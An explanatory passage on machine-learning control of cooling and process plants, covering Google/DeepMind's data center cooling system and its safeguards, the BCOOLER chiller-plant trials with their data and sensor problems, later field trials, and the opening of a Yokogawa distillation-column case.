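Site teams found other uses for the model. When an electrical upgrade forced one site to reroute about 40% of its server traffic for several days, the team used simulations and its own experience to choose new settings, and PUE was about 0.02 lower. Other teams detected faulty readings from newly installed gas meters because measured PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 above the prediction whenever the site burned gas. People made every decision, and Gao left it to the analyst and the operator to use "reasonable discretion" with the predictions.

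### Advice in 2016

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, then joined the work. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe a system that recommended settings. They trained one group of neural networks on historical data to predict the average future PUE, and two more to predict the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour. The system used the temperature and pressure predictions to check that its recommendations would not push the plant past its limits.

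Evans and Gao tested the system on a working data center by switching its recommendations on and off. They write in one paragraph that it cut the energy used for cooling by "up to" 40%, and in another that it did so "consistently" by 40%. They also report a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of the PUE above 1. Both figures can be right if cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% would lower Google's 2013 average PUE from 1.12 to about 1.10.

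Press accounts have often misreported the second figure. VentureBeat and Data Centre Magazine (2026) present it as a 15% improvement in the PUE itself. An improvement of that size would lower the PUE from 1.12 to 0.95, but a PUE can't be below 1 because the whole building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

### Why the operators asked for direct control

In August 2018, Google announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly in several data centers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, trace the idea to the operators who had been using its recommendations. They said they had learned some new practices from the system, but carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could get the savings without the manual work.

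Under direct control, the software chooses settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and each choice can cover several pieces of equipment. Nobody could vet and enter that many changes for long. An operator can keep up with hourly advice, the interval DeepMind's patent gives as an example, but the plant then holds each setting for an hour while the weather and server load change. VentureBeat quotes Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data center operator, as saying that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments, with fewer mistakes.

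Google probably switched to direct control well before announcing it. It first filed a patent application on direct control in April 2017, and the graph of savings in Gamble and Gao's post begins in September 2017.

### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, software in Google's cloud reads thousands of sensors in the cooling plant. Neural networks predict the effect of different combinations of settings, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy while staying within the safety limits. It sends those settings to the data center, where the local control system checks and applies them.

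Two patent documents give more detail, though a patent describes ways of building a system and not necessarily the one its owner installed. *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explains how the software might choose settings. The software first lists the possible combinations, such as tower water at 68 degrees, condenser pumps at 500 revolutions a minute and 10 cooling units running. It divides each continuous setting into steps to keep the list finite, so a valve has 21 possible positions from 0 to 1. Seven settings with 21 values each already make about 1.8 billion combinations, which fits Gamble and Gao's remark that there are billions of potential actions.

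One set of networks then predicts what each combination would do to quantities such as the water temperature over the next hour, and the program discards any that would break a limit. A second set, perhaps ten networks, predicts the PUE for each combination that is left. Each of the ten has learned from a different random sample of the log, so their predictions differ, and the program scores a combination with

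score = m + λ × s

where m is the average of the predictions, s is their standard deviation (how much the networks disagree) and λ is a constant. The lowest score wins. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1, that combination A has an average of 1.100 and a deviation of 0.010, and that combination B has 1.104 and 0.002. A scores 1.110 and B scores 1.106, so the program chooses B, although A has the better average. The networks agree about B, probably because the log holds plenty of similar cases.

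Evans and colleagues also describe an exploring mode, which subtracts the deviation. A then scores 1.090 against 1.102 for B, and the program tries A. A may perform badly, but trying it yields data on settings that the log covers poorly. The engineers can then retrain the networks on the measured results.

### Whether this is reinforcement learning

Writers disagree about whether this method is reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reported that it was, and that it worked by trial and error. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) also classifies it that way. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, won't count it as confirmed unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control. His caution is reasonable, since Google's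 2016 and 2018 announcements never use the term "reinforcement learning".

The best evidence against Rawat comes from a paper that he discusses at length, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind and Google. They call the core of their controller, BCOOLER, a reinforcement-learning algorithm "similar to" the one in Google's data centers. They also list differences between the two systems, such as the number of chillers and how quickly demand changes, but none concerns whether the older system used reinforcement learning. A Jerry Luo is also among the inventors on Google's patent application for direct control. If he is the paper's first author, he was in a position to know how the older system learned.

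In the patents, Evans and colleagues write that the networks learn by supervised learning, which means fitting them to logged inputs with known results, and then that the models contain "a reinforcement learning loop" with a reward signal. The two statements are compatible, because fitting a network to the logged results of past actions, choosing the action with the best prediction, recording what happens and fitting the network again is a recognised form of reinforcement learning. The first two steps alone describe a predictive model with a search for the best action.

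So the system most likely counts as reinforcement learning in a broad sense. ITPro's phrase "trial and error" is misleading, though, because the networks started from years of logged operation and the software discards actions with uncertain predictions. The system also differs from the MPC common in refineries, which plans a sequence of moves. Evans and colleagues describe Google's software as scoring one combination of settings at a time by its average result later on.

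The source of the data matters more to the people at the plant than the label does. Once the software controls the plant, new log entries record its actions instead of the operators'.

### Eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. First, the system estimates its uncertainty and removes low-confidence actions. Then, in two-layer verification, the cloud software checks its chosen settings against a list of limits that the operators wrote, and the data center's control system checks them again against its own limits.

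*Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), the patent application on direct control, describes what the local check might involve. If the limit is 10 cooling towers and 10 are already running, the controller rejects a request for an eleventh. It can also reject settings that have recently been changing too fast or swinging too widely, on the assumption that the predictions have become unstable. If a temperature reading is outside its acceptable range, the controller treats the plant as unfit for machine-learning control, even when the proposed settings look normal.

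The third and fourth mechanisms are continuous monitoring for violations of limits and constant communication between the cloud and the site. In the patent application, the cloud software can send a regular "heartbeat" signal, and if the controller receives nothing for longer than a set time, it switches to its default mode.

The other four concern leaving AI control. If the system breaks a limit, it automatically fails over to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in equipment settings. Ordinary rules and heuristics serve as a backup. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the software's. Gao and colleagues add that, during the handover, the controller holds the last settings known to be good, then passes control to a default system with hard-coded rules.

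When the AI drops out, automatic rules therefore take over, and no operator has to adjust valves by hand. This makes Google's case easier than that of plants where people had been making the adjustments themselves. An operator who has not run the cooling by hand for a year may never need to. But someone still has to keep the rules up to date. They suit the equipment and server loads for which engineers wrote them, and staff at a site that has run for years under AI control have few chances to notice that a rule is out of date.

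The same arrangement determines how the plant handles anomalies. In Gao and colleagues' design, the controller leaves machine-learning mode when equipment fails, a sensor reading is out of range or the controller loses communication with other equipment. The rules then take over, so an operator dealing with a broken pump has a familiar controller running. But the operator has to start from the state the AI left the plant in, perhaps with more towers running and colder water than the rules would have used.

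Sensor drift is the weak point of these safeguards. A thermometer that reads two degrees low still gives values within its normal range, so it passes the sensor check. All the networks in the cloud receive the same wrong number and may agree on what to do, in which case the uncertainty estimate stays low. If the local controller relies on the same thermometer, its limits are also off by two degrees.

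In the advisory system, an operator reviewed each recommendation before anyone acted on it. Local checks have replaced that review. They apply to all 288 choices a day and are not affected by fatigue, but they can only catch faults that an engineer has anticipated and expressed as a number. An operator who knew that one tower was due for repair could have rejected a recommendation to rely on it.

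### Smaller savings under direct control

Gamble and Gao report that direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by around 30% after nine months. They measured efficiency in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal. A 30% improvement would take a plant from 0.50 kilowatts per ton to 0.35.

The baseline is the plants' own performance before AI control. Gamble and Gao credit the rise from 12% to 30% to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They may be right, but their curve is a trailing twelve-month average that starts in September, so by July it included a whole winter, and they mention no correction for the weather. Part of the rise could come from the season and part from engineers fixing the software over those months.

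Google says the savings were smaller than the 40% of 2016 because it deliberately restricted the direct controller to a narrower range of settings. The earlier program could suggest unusual settings because a person reviewed every recommendation. Without that review, Google gave up some savings for safety, and it planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

The two numbers also measure different things. The 2016 figure was the cut in cooling energy at one test site while the advice was on, and Google described it as both a maximum and a typical result. The 2018 figure is an average for a system in several data centers. If its historical baseline includes months when operators were already following the software's advice, it leaves out some of the earlier gain. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark,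 but warns that published savings from such systems are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. The 30% figure is more relevant to companies considering direct control, though no outsider has checked either number.

### Where the system runs now

Data Centre Magazine wrote in January 2026 that DeepMind's networks run across Google's global data center fleet. The article is weak evidence for how far the system has spread, because Google's 2018 announcement claimed only "multiple" data centers and the magazine applies the 40% figure from the 2016 test to the whole fleet. In its current answer about the carbon footprint of its data centers' energy use, Google lists custom-built hardware, more efficient AI models and cutting demand when the grid is strained, but doesn't mention the cooling controller. Google may still use the controller widely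 and no longer think it newsworthy.

Gamble and Gao describe the system as operating "safely and dependably", but they also don't say how often it failed over or how often operators took back control. An outsider could learn far more about faults from those numbers than from a list of mechanisms. Frequent overrides would suggest that operators saw problems the software missed. Almost no overrides would mean either that the software is very good or that operators have stopped second-guessing it, and the count alone couldn't show which. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that evidence from real deployments also lags behind the algorithms across learned cooling control.

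### What the operators learned

The operators' main lesson from the advisory system was to spread the cooling load over more equipment. For cooling towers, Gao had explained why in 2014: a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Four towers with their fans at full speed use 4 units of power, while eight towers at half speed move the same air for 8 × 0.5³ = 1 unit. Real fans save a little less than that. Operators who had saved energy by switching equipment off would not easily have tried running twice as much of it.

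Running more equipment doesn't always improve efficiency, however. Gao's curves show the PUE rising as more chillers come on, because a chiller is less efficient when lightly loaded. Running more pumps at the same speed also raises it. An operator who learned from the tower advice only that more equipment is better would be wrong about chillers. As with the kiln rules, operators need to know the reason for the advice, but a recommendation to run another tower doesn't give one.

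Fuenffinger said it was "amazing" to see the AI use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In 2014, Google had saved energy by making the water warmer, so that the tower fans worked less. Either change can save energy. Luo and colleagues saw their own controller produce colder water for a building's chillers. They explain that the towers used more power, but the chillers ran efficiently enough to more than make up for it. Fuenffinger doesn't say whether this happened at Google. He described what the software did and achieved, but his remark doesn't show whether he could have said when colder water stops being worthwhile.

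All of this comes from Google's own announcements and a few quoted remarks by its staff. Gamble and Gao quote only one operator, Fuenffinger. A Daniel Fuenffinger is also named as an inventor on Google's patent application for direct control. If he is the same man, he helped design the system and knew it much better than most of his colleagues. The announcement quotes nobody who had disagreed with the software or switched it off.

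Direct control also removed the operators' opportunity to learn from the software. They learned to run more towers while carrying out its recommendations, because they had to notice each one. Now they can still see on their screens that more towers are running, but nothing prompts them to ask why. Their one remaining task that requires knowledge of the plant is writing the limits. To set a maximum water temperature, someone has to know what the servers can tolerate, but not why the software chooses one setting over another within the limit.

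### Who can explain a setting

Site staff should be able to explain why the system left AI control without understanding a neural network, because the local checks are ordinary rules. A log of those checks would show that the controller rejected a request for an eleventh tower or that a temperature reading was out of range.

Explaining why the software chose 68 degrees is harder, and the people who could do it probably work at Google's offices rather than at the data center, because the networks run in the cloud. With the stored snapshot and the version of the networks in use at the time, an engineer could score the chosen settings again and compare them with the settings the operator would have preferred. Scores of 1.101 for the chosen settings and 1.104 for the operator's would explain the choice, but not whether the prediction was sound. Gao's 2014 method helps with that. He varied one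 input at a time, held the others constant, and checked that the resulting curves agreed with the physics of fans and chillers. This check is less useful for a controller that changes many settings at once.

Google owns the data centers, the software and the laboratory that developed it, so an engineer at a site can, at least in principle, reach the people who trained the networks. At most plants, the engineer would have to ask a vendor.

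Direct control may also have weakened a diagnostic tool that the site teams used to have. In 2014, they found the faulty gas meters because the measured PUE was well above the prediction. That method works as long as the model was trained on accurate readings. If engineers keep retraining the networks on new data, a meter's gradually growing error enters the training data, and the predictions shift to match it, so no gap appears to reveal the fault.

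## Two chiller plants: what logged data can and cannot teach a controller

Google's engineers had millions of records from their own data centers. Luo and colleagues tried a similar algorithm at two sites owned by others, working with Trane, which supplies building management systems, the building equivalent of a DCS. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In their 2022 paper, they are unusually frank about what went wrong. The biggest difficulty was that the plants' logs covered months of operation but contained little evidence of what would happen if someone changed the settings.

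### A plant that ran on fixed rules

A chiller plant moves heat through two loops of water. The chillers take heat from the chilled water that circulates through the building and transfer it to the condenser water, which carries it to the cooling towers. If the tower fans run faster, the condenser water comes back colder and the chillers need less power.

At both sites, a program called the sequence of operations decided which chillers, towers and pumps to run and at what setpoints. Engineers write such rules from physics and past experience, and the rules tend to be coarse. For example, the program kept the condenser water setpoint at one value in conditions where the learned controller, BCOOLER, later chose a range of lower ones. The operating records therefore came from a program following rules, with no operator making these adjustments hour by hour.

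### One decision, step by step

BCOOLER made a decision every five minutes and had one minute to make it. It worked from 50 measurements, which the engineers had picked out of 176, and it had 12 settings to choose. They included the water temperature of each of three chillers, the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run, the temperature of the tower water and the flow in the condenser loop. A decision went like this:

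1. A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the neural networks looked only 15 minutes ahead.
2. The program generated combinations of the other settings, most of them close to the current ones and a few further away. It dropped any combination that broke a limit on the settings themselves, and kept at most 100,000.
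3. Ten neural networks predicted the results of every combination. Each network produced 25 numbers: the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements, such as a water temperature, would reach in that time.
4. The program dropped the combinations that might break one of those 24 limits. To be cautious, it added the networks' standard deviation to their average prediction. If the limit is 45°F, the average 44.7°F and the deviation 0.5°F, the total is 45.2°F and the combination goes.
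5. In 95% of decisions, the program took the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power, again after adding the standard deviation. In the other 5% it picked at random, with better odds for combinations that looked cheap or on which the networks disagreed.
6. The building management system ran its own safety checks, changed the settings if it had to, and applied them.

The engineers retrained the networks every day on the latest data. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed 15-minute window partly because facility managers find it easier to understand. Researchers more often add up all future results and give the distant ones less weight.

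"Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning" calls BCOOLER's outputs recommendations, but nobody approved each one. Once the building's operator flipped a switch, the management system accepted them automatically, so BCOOLER controlled the plant directly.

### Settings that never varied

Early versions of the networks predicted the plant's energy use well, but when the engineers changed only a setting in the input, the prediction often didn't change. The predictions depended on the weather, the load and the other measurements, but not on the settings. That made the networks useless for control, since the program chooses between combinations of settings by comparing their predicted results.

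The logs explain why. The sequence of operations always did the same thing in the same conditions, and it left many settings unchanged for the whole period. A little algebra shows how much damage this does. Suppose that a plant's power E (in kilowatts) depends on the cooling load L (in tons) and the speed of the tower fans u (in percent):

E = a + bL + cu

The controller needs c, the effect of the fan speed. But suppose the old rules always set the fan speed in proportion to the load, so that u = kL in every record. Putting kL in place of u gives

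E = a + (b + kc)L

The data determine a and the sum b + kc, but not b and c separately. With k = 0.1, a = 100 and b + kc = 0.5, the three versions below fit the log equally well. The last two columns give the power each predicts at a load of 500 tons.

| Version | b | c | Fans at 50%, as in the log | Fans at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster fans save power | 0.6 | −1 | 350 kW | 340 kW |
| Fan speed makes no difference | 0.5 | 0 | 350 kW | 350 kW |
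| Faster fans waste power | 0.4 | +1 | 350 kW | 360 kW |

A longer log doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same sum. Testing the model on records the engineers held back doesn't help either, because the fans follow the load in those records too and all three versions pass. BCOOLER's networks had learned something like the middle row.

The safeguard in steps 4 and 5 doesn't catch this fault. It penalises combinations on which the ten networks disagree, and networks that all ignore the fan speed disagree no more at 60% than at 50%. Luo and colleagues trained all ten on the same data, with different starting weights and in a different order, so nothing in the training pushed them to differ on an effect that the data didn't determine.

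Economists call this the identification problem: whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally not faced it, because they usually own the simulator that generates their data and can vary whatever they like. Luo and colleagues had no simulator accurate enough for these plants.

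An operator with 20 years' experience who always sets the fans to a tenth of the load leaves the same log as an automatic controller that follows that rule. The better and more consistent the operator, the less an engineer can learn from the records about any other way of running the plant.

Inconsistent operators leave more varied records, but the reason for the variation matters. If an operator speeds up the fans whenever a chiller sounds rough, the log will show high fan speeds alongside high power use, and a model trained on it will predict that fast fans waste power. The chiller caused the high power use, but nobody recorded the noise. Variation is useful when it is unrelated to the state of the plant, as when the day shift happens to prefer faster fans than the night shift.

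### Making the networks respond to the settings

Ordinary measures of accuracy had missed the fault, so the engineers first needed another way to detect it. They borrowed the unit test, which programmers use to check one small piece of code at a time. Each test took one record from the log, changed one setting, and compared the change in the network's prediction with the change the engineers expected. One test started from chillers set to 42°F and moved the setpoint half a degree in each direction. A chiller normally uses less power when it makes warmer water, so a model that predicts no change fails.

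The expected values came from cooling specialists and from analysis of the logs. The specialists said, for example, that running too many chillers at a low load wastes energy. The engineers checked this by comparing records with similar outdoor conditions. At around 200 tons, two chillers used more power than one, but at 800 tons they used less.

They collected a few dozen relationships like this one, divided the model's error on each by a typical size for that relationship so that large quantities wouldn't dominate, and averaged the results into a single score. If the specialists expect a cut of 6 kW, the model predicts 1 kW and the typical size is 10 kW, that test contributes 0.5. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to put a new model into service. It is only as good as the specialists' expectations. Where those came from the same logs as the training data, the test can't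 reveal an error that both share, so it depended heavily on the specialists' knowledge of physics.

The engineers next cut down the inputs, because the networks had been able to predict from the measurements without using the settings. They started with the settings that directly affected each prediction and added back only a few measurements. They also divided each network into parts with separate inputs, since a prediction of water flow may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, while a prediction of energy needs almost every setting. Ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse, which the engineers accepted to get a model that responded to the settings.

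Dropping inputs can't add information that a log lacks. Without the load in the example above, the model would have to explain power by fan speed alone. Its estimate would be that each extra percentage point of fan speed adds 5 kW, when in the first version of the table it reduces power by 1 kW. Luo and colleagues knew of this danger and tried to choose measurements that would not mislead the networks, but that choice requires knowledge of the plant.

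The networks still got some relationships wrong. The condenser pumps use a lot of power, yet the networks could not learn how the number of pumps running affected total power use. So the engineers discarded the old controller's records, which outnumbered BCOOLER's own by about ten to one, and trained only on the data BCOOLER had produced.

Statistics makes this less odd than it sounds. If someone varies the fan speed independently of the load, the error in the estimate of c is roughly

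s / (d × √n)

where s is the random scatter in power, d is the typical size of the variation in fan speed and n is the number of independent records. Take a scatter of 20 kW and one day of data, about 300 records. If the fan speed wanders by only 1 point, the error is about 1.2 kW per point, which is too large to tell whether faster fans save or waste power. If it varies by 5 points, the error is 0.23. A log ten times as long with the smaller variation gives 0.37, still worse than the single day. Successive five-minute records resemble each other, so the real errors would be larger in every case.

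This explains why BCOOLER's own data were more useful, but not why the engineers had to discard the rest. In a simple equation like this one, adding the old records would do no harm. Luo and colleagues suggest that the strong correlations in the old data kept the networks from separating the effects. That seems plausible, because about ten-elevenths of the score of a network trained on the mixture would have come from records where the settings hardly mattered, but it remains a hypothesis. They could not test any of their remedies separately, because each comparison would have meant running two controllers side by side for longer than the trial allowed.

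Getting informative data also meant experimenting on occupied buildings. With 288 decisions a day, a 5% rate of random choices means about 14 random choices a day. The limits still applied to those choices, but they protect the building only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

### Alternating days

For three months at each site, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the sequence of operations, so both controllers ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. They excluded the two hours after each switch and grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and load. They then compared the controllers within each group and weighted each group by the time the plant had spent in it.

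BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often. Before the trial, engineers had checked the equipment and improved the old rules by retuning the sequence of operations. Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that the savings over an average, neglected plant would probably be larger. The retuning also suggests that a neglected plant could get part of those savings without a learned controller.

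The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot days the equipment runs near its capacity, which leaves the controller fewer choices. Each trial took place as the weather was changing between warm and cool, and Luo and colleagues take this variety of conditions as a sign that the results would hold all year. A trial through a hot summer might well show smaller savings.

Switching controllers daily can bias the comparison because a building stores heat. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) explain how this can make a new controller look better than it is in a short test. If the new controller lets a building drift from its usual temperature, the walls and floors drift as well, and the old controller then uses energy to bring them back. They expect the effect to last a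 few days at most, which is still longer than the two hours that Luo and colleagues cut. The bias was probably small here, because BCOOLER controlled only the water and had to keep it within the managers' temperature limits. The measured energy also covers only the chiller plant. It leaves out the fans that blow air across the chilled water, which may use more electricity when the water is warmer.

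### Fifty-nine limits and twenty-four more

Before the trials, the engineers asked the facility managers for a complete list of limits. They ended up with 59 limits on the settings, which BCOOLER was never allowed to break, and 24 on the measurements, where small violations were acceptable.

According to Luo and colleagues, the managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but found it much harder to list every possible wrong situation in advance, which nobody had asked them to do before. This was partly because the old controller kept to its usual settings, so the managers had not seen most of the ways the plant could go wrong and had no occasion to decide what to forbid. The engineers' other plan was to attach a penalty to each violation, but that would have meant asking a manager how many kilowatt-hours one degree was worth, and they found such numbers very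 hard to get.

Even a familiar limit can be awkward to write down. One at these sites had this form, with the letters changed:

limit = min(C, 3 + max(H, min(W, W + (H − W)/(q − p) × (o − p))))

The limit looks like the common practice of sending out colder water in hotter weather. Suppose that the water should be 50°F (W) when the outdoor temperature o is 60°F (p) or below, and 44°F (H) when it is 80°F (q) or above, with a tolerance of 3 degrees and a ceiling C of 52°F. On a 70°F day, the innermost part of the formula gives 50 − 0.3 × 10 = 47°F, and adding the tolerance makes the limit 50°F. On a 90°F day, the limit is 47°F. A manager might say "colder when it's hot, within reason", but an engineer then has to choose six numbers, some of which may change over time.

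The limits could also conflict. Suppose one rule lets the tower setpoint change by at most 1°F per step, and another keeps it at least 5°F above the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. The setpoint is 70°F, and a front raises the wet-bulb temperature from 65°F to 67°F. The second rule now requires at least 72°F and the first allows at most 71°F, so no setting satisfies both. In cases like this, BCOOLER produced no action and the plant went back to the sequence of operations. The engineers then had to find out which limits had conflicted and ask Trane which ones mattered.

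They found other mistakes by comparing BCOOLER's choices with the old controller's. Several times the old controller had done something that the list forbade and that BCOOLER would have done if allowed. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax those limits. Relaxing them was probably right in most cases, since the plants had run that way without complaint. But this procedure assumes that whatever the old controller did was safe, so it would also remove a limit that had a good reason nobody remembered.

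### Drifting sensors and dirty chillers

Each chiller has a thermometer on its outlet, and another thermometer sits on the common pipe that all the chillers feed. When only one chiller is running, its thermometer and the one on the pipe should read about the same. At these plants they often didn't, and in one case the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher.

The old way of running the plant would set the chiller to 45°F, the upper limit for the water in the common pipe. The water in the pipe would then be 43°F, and the chiller would waste energy making it colder than necessary. BCOOLER's networks learned from the data that a chiller setpoint of 47°F gave 45°F in the pipe, and the controller used that setpoint. Luo and colleagues count this among its improvements.

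Choosing 47°F is an improvement only if the thermometer on the pipe is the accurate one. If the chiller's thermometer were right and the pipe's read 2°F low, the log would look the same and BCOOLER would still choose 47°F, but the building would receive water 2°F above the limit while the pipe's thermometer read 45°F. The networks can learn the difference between the two readings, but not which thermometer is wrong. Someone has to put a third thermometer in the water to find that out. BCOOLER used the pipe's reading because the managers had defined the limit by that thermometer.

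The correction also hides the fault from the people who could repair it. Under the old rules, water at 43°F when the setpoint was 45°F might have led a technician to check the instruments. Under BCOOLER the water temperature reads 45°F, as it should. The only odd number on the screen is the 47°F setpoint, which a technician could reasonably blame on the software.

Recalibration then makes the learned correction wrong. If a technician fixes the chiller's thermometer on Monday morning, a setpoint of 47°F now gives water at 47°F. BCOOLER keeps choosing such values until its data reflect the change or until it breaks the limit by more than the tolerance, at which point the system returns the plant to the sequence of operations. One chart in the paper shows a sudden jump of this kind after a calibration.

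Mineral scale, bacterial films and corrosion have a similar but slower effect, reducing a chiller's capacity as they build up over months or years. Cleaning restores its efficiency at once, so the older records then describe a less efficient machine. The trials were too short to show how well daily retraining corrects for these changes.

The engineers also found more ordinary faults: missing data, physically impossible readings, sensors stuck on one value, and units that didn't match those in the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these while BCOOLER was running, and filled short gaps with recent readings. The checklist the team compiled at the first site made work at the second much quicker.

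### Who found the faults, and what the staff knew

The team at DeepMind and Google did most of the diagnosis, together with Trane. It built tools for tracing bad data, and found some problems only by watching BCOOLER closely or by noticing that the system had switched it off. The paper has 36 authors, nine of them at Trane and none at either site. The facility managers said which limits were real and helped sort out the sensors.

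The team could also compare BCOOLER with a controller whose rules engineers could read, because the sequence of operations still ran every second day. An engineer who wondered why BCOOLER had left a second tower off could look up what the old rules did in similar weather, then check whether a limit had kept BCOOLER from doing the same. Few plants would keep this advantage for long. Once a plant has run on a learned controller for years, its old rules may no longer suit the equipment, and an engineer learns less from comparing the controller with them.

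For the same reason, the staff lost little of their understanding of the plant. They still saw the old rules at work on alternate days, and the fallback was the program they already knew. Either Trane or DeepMind could switch BCOOLER off if its choices made them uneasy, and after any exit it could resume only when someone at Trane switched it back on. Luo and colleagues don't report what the building staff thought of BCOOLER's strategies. The engineers worked out those strategies afterwards by analysing the data, and someone watching the screens would have seen only that setpoints that used to stay fixed now changed. The staff may have gained something from writing the list of limits, because they wrote down a good deal that they had kept in their heads.

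### Live trials since

Tests like this one are still rare. Khabbazi and colleagues counted 2,892 papers on predictive control and reinforcement learning for heating and cooling buildings, and found that only 4% reported a test in a real building. Sixteen of those tested reinforcement learning. In their judgement, 71% of the field papers used methods that may give unreliable savings, because they compared the new controller with a simulated baseline, controlled only part of a building or ran for less than a week. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 27% in tests on part of a building and 13% in tests on whole buildings. After they removed the doubtful tests, the average for commercial buildings was 15%. Luo and colleagues' savings of 9% and 13% are below that average, but their controller was compared with a retuned rival.

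Every reinforcement learning controller in the review was first trained in some kind of simulator. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did without a simulator, as Luo and colleagues had, and also ran no experiments on the plant during training. They worked in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China, where each air-cooling unit had its own PID controller. They trained on 15 and 20 months of logs, which had the same problem as the chiller plant data because the fans often ran at almost the same speed for long periods.

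Zhan and colleagues made up for the information missing from the log by adding assumptions. A graph of the room represented which sensors were near each other and which cooling units affected them. Another condition, derived from the symmetry of physical laws under time reversal, required a model that predicts forwards in time to agree with one that predicts backwards. Heat flow lacks this symmetry, since heat doesn't flow back from cold air to hot, but the condition does rule out many models that merely fit the log. A penalty also kept the learned settings close to those the PID controllers had used. In the earlier example, the assumptions would supply some of the information about c that the log lacks, and the penalty would limit the damage if they were wrong.

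The data center's operator let the learned controller run four cooling units in a room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Over 2,000 hours, the units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14 to 21%, and the cold air never exceeded its 25°C limit. The 21% figure compares one day in November, with every unit under the learned controller, with one day in May under PID control. A steadier comparison over two successive fortnights also favoured the learned controller at every level of server load, but it covered only four units. The old controllers were the default ones, tuned conservatively by hand, so the result isn't comparable with the one against Trane's retuned rules. On a small test rig with a stricter limit, two other learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm.

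The gradual handover also helped with oversight. While the learned controller ran only some units, staff could watch both methods respond to the same event in the same room. When the load on one rack dropped sharply and then rose again, a PID-controlled unit kept its fan speed constant, while a unit under the learned controller adjusted its own.

Other groups have moved toward longer and fairer tests. Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026), in *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, describe a prolonged trial in several occupied buildings on a district heating network, and complain that most earlier work stopped at simulations or short trials. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* compares conventional control, a published set of good-practice rules and reinforcement learning in the same test building at Oak Ridge National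 Laboratory in Tennessee. This design separates what learning adds from what better rules would achieve. Only 13 of the 104 field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed report the costs of installing and maintaining the controller or discuss related difficulties, and the engineering time that BCOOLER needed at each site suggests that these costs are not small.

Zhan and colleagues propose to keep their controller up to date by retraining it on fresh logs every few months. Those logs would come from the learned controller, which chooses nearly the same settings whenever the measurements are the same, so it would again be hard to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the room's state. Keeping the old PID records in the training data would help, because the two controllers chose different settings in similar conditions. A small share of deliberate variation, like BCOOLER's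 5%, would also help, if the operator of a working data center would allow it.

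## The Yokkaichi distillation column: reinforcement learning takes over two valves

Google's software and BCOOLER mostly choose setpoints, and ordinary control equipment carries them out. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller directly sets the openings of two valves that operators used to adjust by hand about every 15 minutes. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began in August 2020, and JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa built the controller, supplies the plant's DCS, and has since taken its algorithm to a gas plant at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia. ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery uses an unrelated system from Preferred Networks.

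### Why people moved the valves

The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of the synthetic rubber in tires, seals and hoses. The butadiene arrives mixed with other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature, so separating them takes a lot of heat. Some of that heat comes from a boiler and some is waste heat from other processes, which costs almost nothing but varies in supply. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa, explains that operators had to balance the two heat sources while holding the liquid level in the column steady.

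A PID loop would hold the level steady whether the heat came from waste or from expensive steam. APC's failure is harder to explain, because APC is normally used to coordinate several valves and balance competing goals. According to Yokogawa (2022), APC performs poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the raw material and changes to the machinery. Rain and sudden cold also disturbed this column. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, four members of the production team recall that the plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with both the DCS and APC. They don't describe the attempts, so a better APC project might have succeeded.

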